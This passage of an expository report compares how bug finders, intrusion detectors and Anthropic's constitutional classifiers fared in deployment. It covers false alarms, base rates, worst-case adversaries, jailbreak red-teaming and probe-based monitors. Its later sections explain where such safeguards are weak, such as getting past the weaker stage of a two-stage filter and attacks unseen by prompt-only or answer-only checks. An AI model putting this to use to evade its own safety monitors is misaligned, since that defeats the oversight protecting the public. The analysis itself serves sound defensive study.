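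The tool became compulsory for Microsoft's own drivers about five years later, during the development of Windows 7. *SLAM2* (Ball, Bounimova and colleagues, 2010) attributes this to a new version of the engine that reduced false alarms from 25.7 percent to under 4 percent on an older, widely used class of drivers. The paper's figures count runs without a useful answer as false alarms. Although the tool ran after all the others, it found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, and Microsoft fixed all the bugs in its own code. Engineers and interns with no background in verification wrote or revised about 150 of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version, although a senior manager had once remarked that writing a rule took a PhD.

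In practice, the tool's results fell somewhat short of proof. The team stopped any run that took more than 20 minutes, and while building the second engine it found that the first could pass faulty code. Microsoft has since retired the tool and replaced it with CodeQL. The company's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* gives three reasons for the change: CodeQL works on more kinds of driver projects, has a dedicated team at GitHub, and lets developers write their own checks. Microsoft conceded that CodeQL could not yet match the old tool's checks or user experience.

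### Coverity

Researchers from Stanford University founded Coverity to sell their bug finder. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) recall their routine in the lab, which was to write some checks, run them on a few million lines of code (usually Linux), count the bugs and publish. They had given up soundness from the start and skipped code that was hard to analyse, which was controversial among researchers around 2000. Even early versions of the tool found hundreds of errors. The founders thought it needed little more than "a pretty box" to become a commercial product.

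Coverity's first difficulty was getting at the customer's code. Its tool reran the commands a customer used to build its software and substituted itself for the compiler. This worked until a customer used a different build system. At another company, the tool misread the name of a directory, and the build deleted every file on the machine. Coverity switched to watching the build as it ran and recording what it did.

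The tool then had to parse the code, which was difficult because compilers accept code that the official language standard forbids, and programmers write whatever their compiler accepts. One nonstandard line in a file that all the others included could stop the whole analysis. Coverity kept a full-time team of some of its best engineers on this problem, and sometimes bought obsolete compilers on eBay to find out what they accepted.

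Problems with users were harder to solve. In the lab, the people reading the reports had built the tool, but customers tended to label any report they didn't understand as false. In Coverity's experience, false positive rates above 30 percent easily caused trouble because people began to ignore the tool and missed real bugs among the false reports. The company aimed for less than 20 percent in its established checks. The first few reports mattered most, since a user who saw three false ones in a row was likely to dismiss the product. Although Coverity could find concurrency errors, which are mistakes in how simultaneous parts of a program interact, it left out checks for them for many years because it could not explain the errors to many customers.

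Improvements to the analysis could also annoy customers. At one company, staff had fixed about 1,200 of 2,400 reported errors when an upgrade raised the count to 3,600, and their manager was furious. Coverity tried to keep the change in results below 5 percent per release, which ruled out whole classes of techniques. By December 2009 it had about 700 customers, with more than a billion lines of code in total. Coverity's percentages are rules of thumb from its own sales and support work, but it had a commercial reason to get them right.

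### Infer at Facebook

Infer grew out of research at two London universities between 2005 and 2011. Facebook acquired the tool and its developers in 2013 by buying their start-up, Monoidics, according to a case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research. The tool looks for errors such as a program trying to use data that isn't there. Many of these errors come from several procedures acting together. Infer summarises what each procedure does and reuses the summaries, so when one procedure changes, it does not have to analyse all the others again.

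*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes two ways of delivering results from Infer, a static analysis tool. At first, Infer ran every night on the whole codebase of Facebook's Android app and produced a list of issues. The team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best placed to resolve them. Developers fixed almost none of the assigned issues, although the team had worked hard on accuracy and thought that fewer than 20 percent of the reports were false.

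The team then ran the same analysis on each code change when a developer submitted it for review. Infer posted its warnings as comments in the review tool, normally only about problems the change had introduced. The fix rate rose to more than 70 percent, while the false positive rate stayed the same.

This astonished the analysis experts but not the developers, who offered two explanations. First, a developer who receives a bug report about old code has to stop working on her current problem and recall another, which takes time and effort, whereas during code review she is already thinking about the code in question. Second, it is often hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, because its author may have left the company, but a warning about a new change goes to the person making it. Infer aims to finish in 15 to 20 minutes because a comment that arrives an hour later may miss the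 review.

Facebook's developers also changed what the researchers built. In 2016 the team was working on a tool to prove that code contained no data races, in which two parts of a program access the same data at once and at least one of them alters it. The team planned to launch the tool about a year later, but Android engineers who were about to split the app's work into parallel threads asked for help sooner. The team gave up on proving the absence of races and built a faster tool, RacerD. Its supporting theorem instead shows that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real races. Developers made over 2,500 fixes in response to RacerD in the year to March 2018. They acted on only about half of its reports, but said they valued them because such errors are hard to debug.

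### Google's three failures and Tricorder

Google began with FindBugs, a university tool that finds suspicious patterns in Java programs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) reports three failed attempts to make it part of engineers' work.

In 2006 Google ran FindBugs nightly on its whole codebase and put the results on a dashboard, but few engineers visited it. Google then filed bug reports for the most important findings. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of 9,473 and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16 percent of those they had reviewed. Many of the bugs were real but not worth the trouble of fixing. Google's third attempt showed the warnings in code review, as Facebook later did, but Google dropped it in 2011. Developers had lost confidence in the tool because of false alarms,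 and individual settings meant that colleagues saw different warnings on the same code.

Google replaced it with checks in two places, depending on how reliable each check was. It put the most reliable ones in the compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, and a failed check there stops the code from compiling. The rest appeared in code review through a platform called Tricorder.

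| | Compiler error | Comment in code review |
|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful warnings allowed | None | Less than 10 percent |
| Fix | Easy, and automatic if possible | May need thought |
| Subject | Correctness only | Also style and simplification |
| Old cases in the codebase | Tool team gets them fixed before launch | Can stay until someone changes the code |

The limit of 10 percent applies to what Sadowski and her co-authors call effective false positives, which are warnings that developers took no positive action on. So a correct warning counts against the tool if a developer misunderstands and ignores it, while a mistaken warning doesn't count if it leads someone to tidy up the code. Every Tricorder warning has a "Not useful" button, and clicking it files a bug with the team that owns the check. If the share of such clicks exceeds 10 percent, the Tricorder team switches the check off until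 its owners improve it. One check's warnings were all correct, but about once a week someone disputed one because the message was unclear. The complaints stopped after the owners rewrote the message.

In January 2018 Tricorder analysed about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and the warnings received 250 "Not useful" clicks a day. Those 250 clicks probably undercount the unhelpful warnings, since a developer who ignores a warning leaves no click. Sadowski chose the limit somewhat arbitrarily, but she and her colleagues report that it suits developers and matches the cut-off at other companies.

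Google's widely deployed checks were relatively simple. The company had not made advanced analysis across many procedures a priority, partly because of the cost and the false alarms. Most of the work of writing checks moved outside the central team, which had contributed only 21 of Tricorder's 146 analysers. Management generally did not require engineers to use any of the analysers.

### Why placement mattered as much as accuracy

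Facebook's comparison was not a controlled experiment. The nightly list was short and could include old bugs in code that already seemed to work, whereas the review comments concerned new ones. Some of the rise in the fix rate may therefore reflect better targets as well as better timing. A survey at Google is consistent with this. Developers considered 74 percent of the problems flagged by the compiler to be real, against 21 percent of those flagged in code already in the codebase. Sadowski and her colleagues attribute the difference to testing and review, which have usually caught the serious errors by then. The same kind of warning is less useful when it comes late, and acting on it takes more work because a developer has to reopen code that colleagues have tested and approved.

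Google's third attempt showed that good placement does not make up for inaccuracy. Lists can also work. Most of Coverity's customers ran its product overnight. Facebook's security tool, Zoncolan, sends all its alarms to a dashboard for security engineers, whose job includes reading them, and shows ordinary developers only the more reliable categories. In six months, its checks on new changes prevented 211 severe problems, and the dashboard led to the detection of another 122. Facebook tolerates more false alarms from Zoncolan because a missed security flaw does more harm. A safety team at an AI lab could likewise accept more false alarms from a monitor than a product team would, if it had enough people to read the flags.

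### What language models changed by 2026

Large language models have made it much easier to find bugs in code that older tools had already checked. The open-source project curl, whose data-transfer software runs in more than 20 billion installations, had fixed everything that Coverity, CodeQL and several other analysers reported. In autumn 2025 a researcher using ZeroPath, an AI-based analyser, sent the project a list of more than 200 suspected problems. In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reports about 50 fixes from that list and remarkably few complete false positives. He dismissed many of the other items as too minor to bother with. Roughly three quarters of the list were effective false positives by Google's definition, but he was delighted with it. Like Facebook's security engineers, he was reading it to find flaws, and it did not interrupt other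 work.

The new tools can read code without building it, which removes one of Coverity's early obstacles and lets them check configurations that older analysers never reached. They can detect when a comment contradicts the code or when the code violates a network protocol. They also tend to explain flaws well and often propose repairs, which may make it practical to report the complicated errors that Coverity once left out. By May 2026, Stenberg (2026) had counted 200 to 300 bug fixes from AI tools over eight to ten months. The curl project was also using AI tools to review code. Stenberg had found these reviewers underwhelming the previous autumn, but they now regularly caught mistakes before the project merged a change.

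Companies can also use language models to filter the output of older analysers. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study on a company's own code, found that the best method sorted real bugs from false alarms with 93 to 94 percent accuracy. Its recall, the share of relevant cases it caught, was below the 90 percent the company expected. The study concluded that the method could replace at least one round of manual review, but not all.

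Open-source maintainers' burden has shifted from finding bugs to checking reports. Curl received so many worthless AI-written reports that it stopped paying rewards for security reports. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) quotes Stenberg in April as saying that the junk was no longer a problem. Reports then became better but also more numerous, so maintainers still had many to read. People also still have to check the findings of good tools. When Anthropic's Mythos model analysed curl that spring, its report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Curl's security team spent hours checking them and found only one to be real, of low severity.

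## Machine-learning intrusion detection and the problem of an opponent

Network intrusion detection is the search for signs of a break-in in a network's traffic. It resembles misuse detection at an AI lab more closely than static analysis does, because intruders change their methods once a detector starts catching them, while bugs don't adapt to bug finders. Research on automating intrusion detection goes back to about 1980. By 2010 researchers had published a great many detectors based on machine learning, but organisations used hardly any of them.

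The systems that organisations did use mostly relied on signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks that software compares with network traffic. A signature can't catch an attack that nobody has described yet. Researchers hoped to fill this gap with anomaly detection, in which a detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it.

### Why so few detectors left the laboratory

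Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why machine learning had succeeded at recommending products, reading printed characters and filtering spam, but had rarely worked for detecting intrusions in practice. They blamed the nature of the task more than the algorithms, and gave five reasons.

One problem was a lack of training data. Machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than things that are new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector usually has examples of normal traffic only and has to treat everything else as suspicious. That works if the examples cover nearly all normal activity, but they don't on a real network.

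Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in book recommendation. A customer can ignore a bad recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed break-in can do serious damage, so a detector must keep both kinds of error rare.

Sommer and Paxson called their third problem the semantic gap, the difference between what a detector reports and what its operator needs to know. The detector reports unusual traffic, and the analyst has to work out whether somebody has broken in, which often depends on facts about the organisation. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people at security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command for deleting data, so every sale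 set off an alarm for a database attack. A hand-written signature triggered that alarm, so machine learning did not create the gap, but a learned detector that gives no reason for its alarms widens it.

Network traffic also varies so much, both from hour to hour and between networks, that it is hard to say what normal is. Another of Alahmadi's interviewees recalled that his team was caught off guard when a customer's network went quiet on Fridays because the customer kept a different working week.

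The last reason was that detectors were hard to test fairly. Real traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely share it. In 2010 the two standard public datasets were about ten years old and came from a simulated network. Newer datasets have not closed the gap between test results and performance in use. *Operationalizing Cyber Attack Prediction* (2026) cites a detector with 99.92 percent accuracy on one benchmark and still finds a critical gap between such results and deployment. In *Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest* (2026), a learned detector scored well on its benchmark but raised almost no alarms in live laboratory sessions, where the signature-based tool Suricata made most of the useful detections. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) replayed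 18 combinations of detector and dataset, and none could raise an alert as events arrived.

The 2025 survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* concludes that most of Sommer and Paxson's problems still affect the field. Only two of the 20 practitioners surveyed by Alahmadi and colleagues used monitoring tools based on AI or machine learning. Interviewees attributed the low uptake to false alarms, distrust of vendors' claims, a lack of past data to train on, and the absence of any body that could certify a model for government networks. The sample was small and not random. Siva Kumar, Wicker and Swann of Microsoft reported in *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) that conventional anomaly detection did not satisfy analysts there either.

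Security centres did adopt machine learning, but often for a later step than its inventors had planned. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) describes tools that classify, rank and group alerts after rules have produced them. Language models may be following the same pattern. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), Thurner, Jost and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners, most of whom valued these models for reports and summaries but rejected them for detection and incident analysis. The interviews ran from January 2025 to April 2026, so many of these opinions concern models much weaker than today's.

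### The base-rate calculation

Ten years before Sommer and Paxson, Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, had worked out how few false alarms a detector could afford. Write b for the base rate, d for the share of harmful cases that the detector catches, and f for its false positive rate. By Bayes' theorem, the share of alarms that are real is

b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

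Suppose an AI service receives ten million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its detector catches 95 percent of those. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, it also flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, so less than 1 percent of its roughly 10,095 alarms are real. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only 95 false ones, a false positive rate of about 0.00095 percent, or one in 105,000 harmless requests.

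| False positive rate | False alarms | Real alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 95 | 9% |
| 0.00095% | 95 | 95 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 10 | 95 | 90% |

Catching more of the harmful requests barely raises the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught all 100 and still flagged 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, that share would rise only from 0.94 to 0.99 percent.

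The required rate is also hard to verify. A detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 harmless examples could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.3 percent, by the usual 95 percent confidence limit. To show that the rate is below one in 105,000, a team would need to run the detector on more than 300,000 harmless examples without a false alarm, and few research prototypes are tested that way.

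Axelsson's own example was a small computer site with two intrusions a day among a million log records, a base rate he acknowledged was a guess. He estimated that its detector would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 or lower. Studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that most people stop believing an alarm well before half of its signals are false. The published anomaly detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high, while some signature-based systems came close to what he required.

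Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, later measured the problem at an American supercomputing centre. Its rule-based monitoring raised 115 million network alerts between 2018 and 2022. The security team of nine faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and about 0.01 percent of all the alerts were related to a successful attack. Even so, four of the 11 successful attacks in that period could not be detected from the alerts.

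Most of those alerts were technically correct. At least 27 percent concerned attacks that failed, and 49 percent were what analysts call benign triggers, in which a rule correctly matches something that the organisation has a good reason to allow. The 99 percent in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper is an analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that are false positives, and they found that most of these were also benign triggers. A more accurate detector would still raise alerts for benign triggers unless it had information about the organisation. The supercomputing centre has coped partly by automating its response. Since 2020 a router has handled some alerts itself, for example by blocking the address behind them.

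But people have to trust a tool before they let it act on its own. Months before thieves stole card data from the American retailer Target in 2013, the company installed a malware detector for $1.6 million. The detector raised an alarm, which a team in Bangalore passed on to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The tool could have deleted the malicious file automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

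### Average and worst-case performance

An opponent chooses harmful requests based on what the detector catches, whereas the base-rate calculation assumes they arrive regardless. A tool might stop every attack of 99 kinds and none of the hundredth. It would score 99 percent on a test with equal numbers of each kind, but someone who can try all 100 kinds will get through. Even a person who picks kinds at random, without repeating any, has a 50 percent chance of getting through within 50 attempts. Anyone who then learns which kind worked can get through on the first attempt.

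The test and the opponent correspond to different quantities. Let s₁ to sₙ be the tool's chances of stopping each of n kinds of attack, and p₁ to pₙ the share of each kind in the test. Then

average performance = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

worst-case performance = min(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ)

The average depends on a fixed distribution, which the people who built the test chose. The minimum is taken over the permitted attacks, which are all those the opponent has the knowledge, time and access to carry out. In the example, the average is 0.99 and the minimum is 0.

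*Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024) describes a training method that assumes an opponent will observe the trained classifier and respond to it. The defender looks for the classifier that limits the damage from the worst response. The method requires a mathematical description of what the opponent can do, which is easier to write for numerical data than for everything a person might type to a chatbot.

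The minimum is also harder to measure. A successful attack shows that it is low, but a search that finds no such attack may have missed one. Many tests that include an opponent still report an average. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that researchers usually call a model robust if it correctly classifies a certain percentage of deliberately altered test items, and that it is unclear how this applies in deployment. *EMBER2024* (2025), a collection of 3.2 million files for testing malware detectors, includes a separate set of malicious files that no antivirus product caught at first. Testing on these files comes closer to measuring the worst case, but the set is fixed and opponents will write new malware.

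A tool's performance in use can therefore fall even if the tool doesn't change. If opponents learn about the gap and half of all attacks come to use it, average performance drops from 99 to about 50 percent. If they invent a new kind of attack, the minimum performance is taken over more kinds of attack, so it can fall but not rise.

A readiness level can fall in the same way. NASA lowers the level of a proven system when its architecture and environment change, and a misuse detector's environment includes its opponents. When they change their methods, the detector's earlier test results still hold for the old attacks but no longer support the same level. NASA's engineers know when they put an old part on a new spacecraft, but a lab may not learn that its opponents have changed their methods until one of them gets past the detector.

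### A sixth prediction

The first five predictions rest on transfer studies of programming methods and working practices, which nobody was trying to defeat. Attackers do try to defeat intrusion detection, which suggests a sixth prediction.

6. A safety tool that faces an opponent loses readiness even if nobody changes it. Attacks that people devise after its launch should succeed more and more often until its owners retrain or redesign it. A tool would count against this if it went a year or more without an update while skilled people tried to get past it, and new attacks succeeded no more often than at launch. So would a tool that declined only because the lab changed its models or ordinary users changed their habits. A falling number of alarms is poor evidence either way, because a detector goes quiet when misuse stops and also when opponents have learned to avoid it. Better evidence comes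 from repeated red-teaming, in which people with the lab's permission try to make a safeguard fail, or from misuse that comes to light some other way.

Research on malware supports the prediction. *Trident* (2026) explains that detectors trained once gradually get worse as malware authors adapt to them. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared retraining policies in 400 experiments. Detectors retrained whenever the data had shifted were much more accurate than detectors never retrained, and only slightly less accurate than detectors retrained on a schedule. According to *TESSERACT* (2024), badly designed tests hide the decline, for instance when the training data include programs newer than those in the test. It also reports that some classifiers perform unevenly over time even with retraining. These studies give stronger evidence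 that detectors get worse than that malware authors are the cause, because harmless software also changes over the years.

There is also evidence that sophisticated opponents are rarer than the research literature suggests. Academics often attack a detector using its gradients, which measure how small changes in the input affect the output. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an observation by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence that a real intruder has ever done this. But a successful evasion may leave little evidence, and opponents don't need advanced mathematics to adapt. AI labs are also more exposed than the owners of most intrusion detectors, because an intrusion detector reports to its owner, while anyone can send a public chatbot a request and see whether it answers.

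### Why spam and fraud filters succeeded

Spammers and card thieves also adapt, yet email providers and card issuers still rely on filters to detect them. Providers use spam filters even though none has good worst-case performance. The presence of an opponent is therefore not enough to keep a detector out of use.

Companies that run spam filters and card-fraud detectors can retrain them often because new labels are easy to get. Email users mark messages as spam or move good ones out of the spam folder, and cardholders dispute charges they didn't make. Malware labels take more work because experts have to examine the samples. Labels are even harder to get for a lab that wants to detect serious misuse, since a person who has obtained help with a weapon will not report the error. The lab has to find its missed cases through investigations and red-teaming, which are slow and yield few examples.

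Filters also work in layers. An email provider can check a message's sender, links and text, and a card issuer can ask the customer to confirm a payment. Layers can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose the AI service sends its 10,095 alarms to a slower checker, which confirms 95 percent of the real ones and 1 percent of the false ones. About 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined weak signals from many alerts at a company with over 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks with only two false positives.

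The arithmetic for the AI service assumes that the checkers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if engineers trained them on similar data. The results also depend on how a lab combines the checkers. If both must agree before the service blocks a request, false alarms fall, but the service misses more and an opponent needs to get past only one of them. If either can block a request by itself, the opponent has to get past both. A lab that wants protection from an opponent needs this second arrangement, although the checkers' false alarms add up and annoy more customers.

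Most importantly, spam and fraud filters can tolerate failures. A spam message that gets through wastes a few seconds of its reader's time, and a card issuer can refund a stolen payment and cover the loss from its fees. Sommer and Paxson pointed out that engineers can therefore tune a spam filter to protect legitimate mail, even if it misses new kinds of spam. The same tradeoff would defeat the purpose of an anomaly detector, which is to find new kinds of attack. Total harm depends on average performance when each failure does a small, similar amount of harm, but the worst case matters more when a single failure could do most of the harm.

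An AI lab can therefore treat a safety tool like a spam filter when each failure does little damage, can be corrected, and is discovered soon enough for engineers to learn from it. Failing to block a request for fake product reviews roughly meets these conditions. Good average performance is not enough for a tool meant to prevent serious help with a biological weapon, because a failure there does not meet them.

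Even then, the lab does not have to rely on the detector alone. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues that the design of the surrounding system can often contain the risk. A lab could limit the number of attempts, for example by closing an account after three blocked requests. Against the tool that stops 99 of 100 kinds of attack, an attacker would then have a 3 percent chance of finding the gap with one account, and might need as many as 34 accounts to try every kind. But the rule works well only if the false positive rate is low. At 0.1 percent, a harmless customer who sends 3,000 requests can expect three false alarms, so the lab would close the accounts of some of its most active customers.

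## Constitutional classifiers at Anthropic

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses constitutional classifiers to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a single failure could do great harm. The prototype that Anthropic described in January 2025 refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. By November 2026, the company was holding back new models because its classifiers were not yet good enough for them.

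### Two classifiers trained on written rules

Claude models learn during training to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of harmful questions in a subject. Someone without expertise who wants to make a weapon needs detailed answers about many steps and can't tell whether the answers are right. If a jailbreak has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer about each of ten steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers is about 0.6 percent. Sharma and colleagues offered a similar calculation as an illustration. In reality, a jailbreak that works on one question may well work on the next, and a partial answer may be enough for some steps.

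The method starts from a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about permitted and forbidden content. The rules on chemical weapons forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals, for example, and permit explanations of high-school chemistry. Engineers then generate training data from the rules:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
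2. Software translates and rephrases these examples and adds known jailbreaking techniques, so that the classifiers learn to recognise the same content in many forms.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The engineers add a large pool of harmless material from contractors to keep false alarms down.

This method doesn't need real examples of serious misuse, which are scarce. When a new threat appears, engineers can change the rules and generate the data again. Other developers have taken up the idea. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), for instance, presents a classifier that anyone can download and puts particular emphasis on what each rule permits. Every rule also lists legitimate uses that the classifier should allow, such as journalism and defensive analysis, because a topic like cyberattacks includes both harmful and legitimate requests.

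Anthropic trained an input classifier that reads the user's prompt and an output classifier that reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. Users can therefore start reading before the whole answer has been checked. The input classifier also blocks prompts that try to make the answer unreadable to the output classifier.

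### More than 3,000 hours of red-teaming

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. About 183 actively took part. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by classifiers built from the same model, to answer ten forbidden questions. A successful report could earn up to $15,000, and Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all. The researchers estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The headline figure of more than 3,000 hours reflects the low end of that range.

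None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine contained answers with at least that much detail to more than six questions. No report contained answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five questions, and no participant got such answers to more than six across all their reports.

The scores probably make the classifiers look a little worse than they were, because many of the best reports exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading. But participants could collect their money once their answers had half the detail, so they had little reason to go further, and a determined attacker may have more time. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to the surrounding software, which had let some text through after the output classifier flagged it.

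The prototype was unusable as a product. It refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because the researchers had put robustness ahead of everything else. It also used one full-sized model to check another of the same size.

For the revised version of its constitutional classifiers, Anthropic greatly expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds, varied the training data more and switched to the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the new classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They increased the computation needed to produce answers by 23.7 percent. In automated tests, the model refused more than 95 percent of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14 percent without them.

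Comparing the prototype's 44 percent refusal rate with the revised version's 0.38 percent exaggerates the improvement, because the revised classifiers enforced rules only on chemical weapons. With the prototype's broader rules, the same methods wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. That is still a 25-fold reduction, but it would mean about 17,000 wrongful refusals per million conversations. The red-teamers had also attacked the prototype, not the revised version, so the evidence for the revised version's robustness was weaker.

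### What Anthropic's policy required

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Once a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Anthropic had to apply the stricter ASL-3 measures.

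The policy required adequate protection and left the choice of tools open. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for meeting the ASL-3 deployment standard with four layers:

- controls on who gets access to what;
- classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time;
- slower monitoring of answers afterwards;
- a procedure for detecting new jailbreaks and responding quickly.

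The plan appeared three months before the paper, and Sharma and colleagues described their research as part of Anthropic's commitments under the policy. The company already expected to need what they were building.

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, though it had not established this. The safeguards included real-time classifiers, which went into production about four months after the paper appeared.

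By then the classifiers were part of a larger operation. Anthropic's report on the ASL-3 safeguards describes exemptions for some users, such as organisations that legitimately need answers the classifiers would block. Staff manually check these users' legitimacy and information security. The company also kept a bug bounty open, paid outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and prepared several ways to respond to them. Its evidence that the safeguards worked came from red-teaming earlier versions and from tests of release candidates by its own teams and outside partners.

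Anthropic believes that the policy sped up its work on the classifiers, according to AiNews' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy With Risk Reports*. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own policy, but the dates are consistent with its claim. Once the policy applied to Opus 4, the company could not release the model as planned without some protection of this kind, so the people responsible for the launch had a reason to help finish the classifiers. The policy was probably not the only cause. OpenAI, which had its own safety policy, introduced a two-stage filter for biology questions around the same time.

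### Reusing the main model's computation

A separate filter takes a lot of computation because it has to process the conversation again. The main model has already turned the same text into activations, which contain much of the information a filter needs. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested whether a filter could work from those activations. They estimated that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Haiku takes about 25 percent as much computation as running the main model.

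Of the researchers' alternatives, a linear probe needed the least computation. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results into a score. The better probes detected harmful prompts about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. The researchers also retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, which did slightly better than a separate classifier that used about a quarter as much computation as the main model. Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so the paper gives illustrative figures for the added computation, 0.1 percent for the probe and 4.25 percent for the retrained layer.

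A lab can also use a cheap classifier to decide which requests an expensive one should examine. The cost of this arrangement is

total cost = cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage

If a first-stage probe uses 0.1 percent as much computation as the main model and passes 5 percent of requests to a second-stage classifier that uses 25 percent, the average total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25, or 1.35 percent. Running the classifier on every request would use 25 percent. With a full-sized model as the second stage, Cunningham and colleagues found that the best first stages reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy.

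The researchers cautioned that they had not tested adaptive attacks, in which people target the classifier itself. Their test data included 2,500 prompts from the earlier red-teaming, but the people who wrote those prompts had been attacking other classifiers on other models. Probes might do worse under direct attack, partly because they belong to the model that the attacker is manipulating. An attacker could also defeat a two-stage system by getting past the weaker stage alone. The researchers wrote that the methods would need testing against adaptive attacks before any real use.

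### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic carried out such tests for the next version. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in the original design, in which some attacks found by red-teamers looked harmless to a classifier that read only the prompt or only the answer. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads both together. It was harder to defeat but used 50 percent more compute than the original two classifiers.

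Anthropic then put a smaller classifier, which used about a third as much compute, in front of the larger one and passed on only roughly 10 percent of traffic. Total compute fell a great deal, though much of the reduction came from newer models and better engineering. The small classifier still had to process all the traffic and accounted for about 77 percent of the remaining compute, so a probe was the obvious replacement for it.

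Training a probe to classify an answer that the model is still writing is difficult because the training labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange with a harmless beginning would train the probe to flag harmless text. The researchers therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe predicted harm most confidently. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not cause the whole answer to be flagged.

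In the final system, the probe reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their verdicts:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Although the engineers trained the probe and the classifier on similar data, the two work well together because their mistakes are less alike than those of two separate classifiers.

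The researchers compared four designs. They counted a weakness as high-risk if an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and those answers were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | High-risk weaknesses per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
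| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final design ran in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month in December 2025, and its probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic. In about 1,736 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, participants found one high-risk weakness and no attack that worked on all eight questions.

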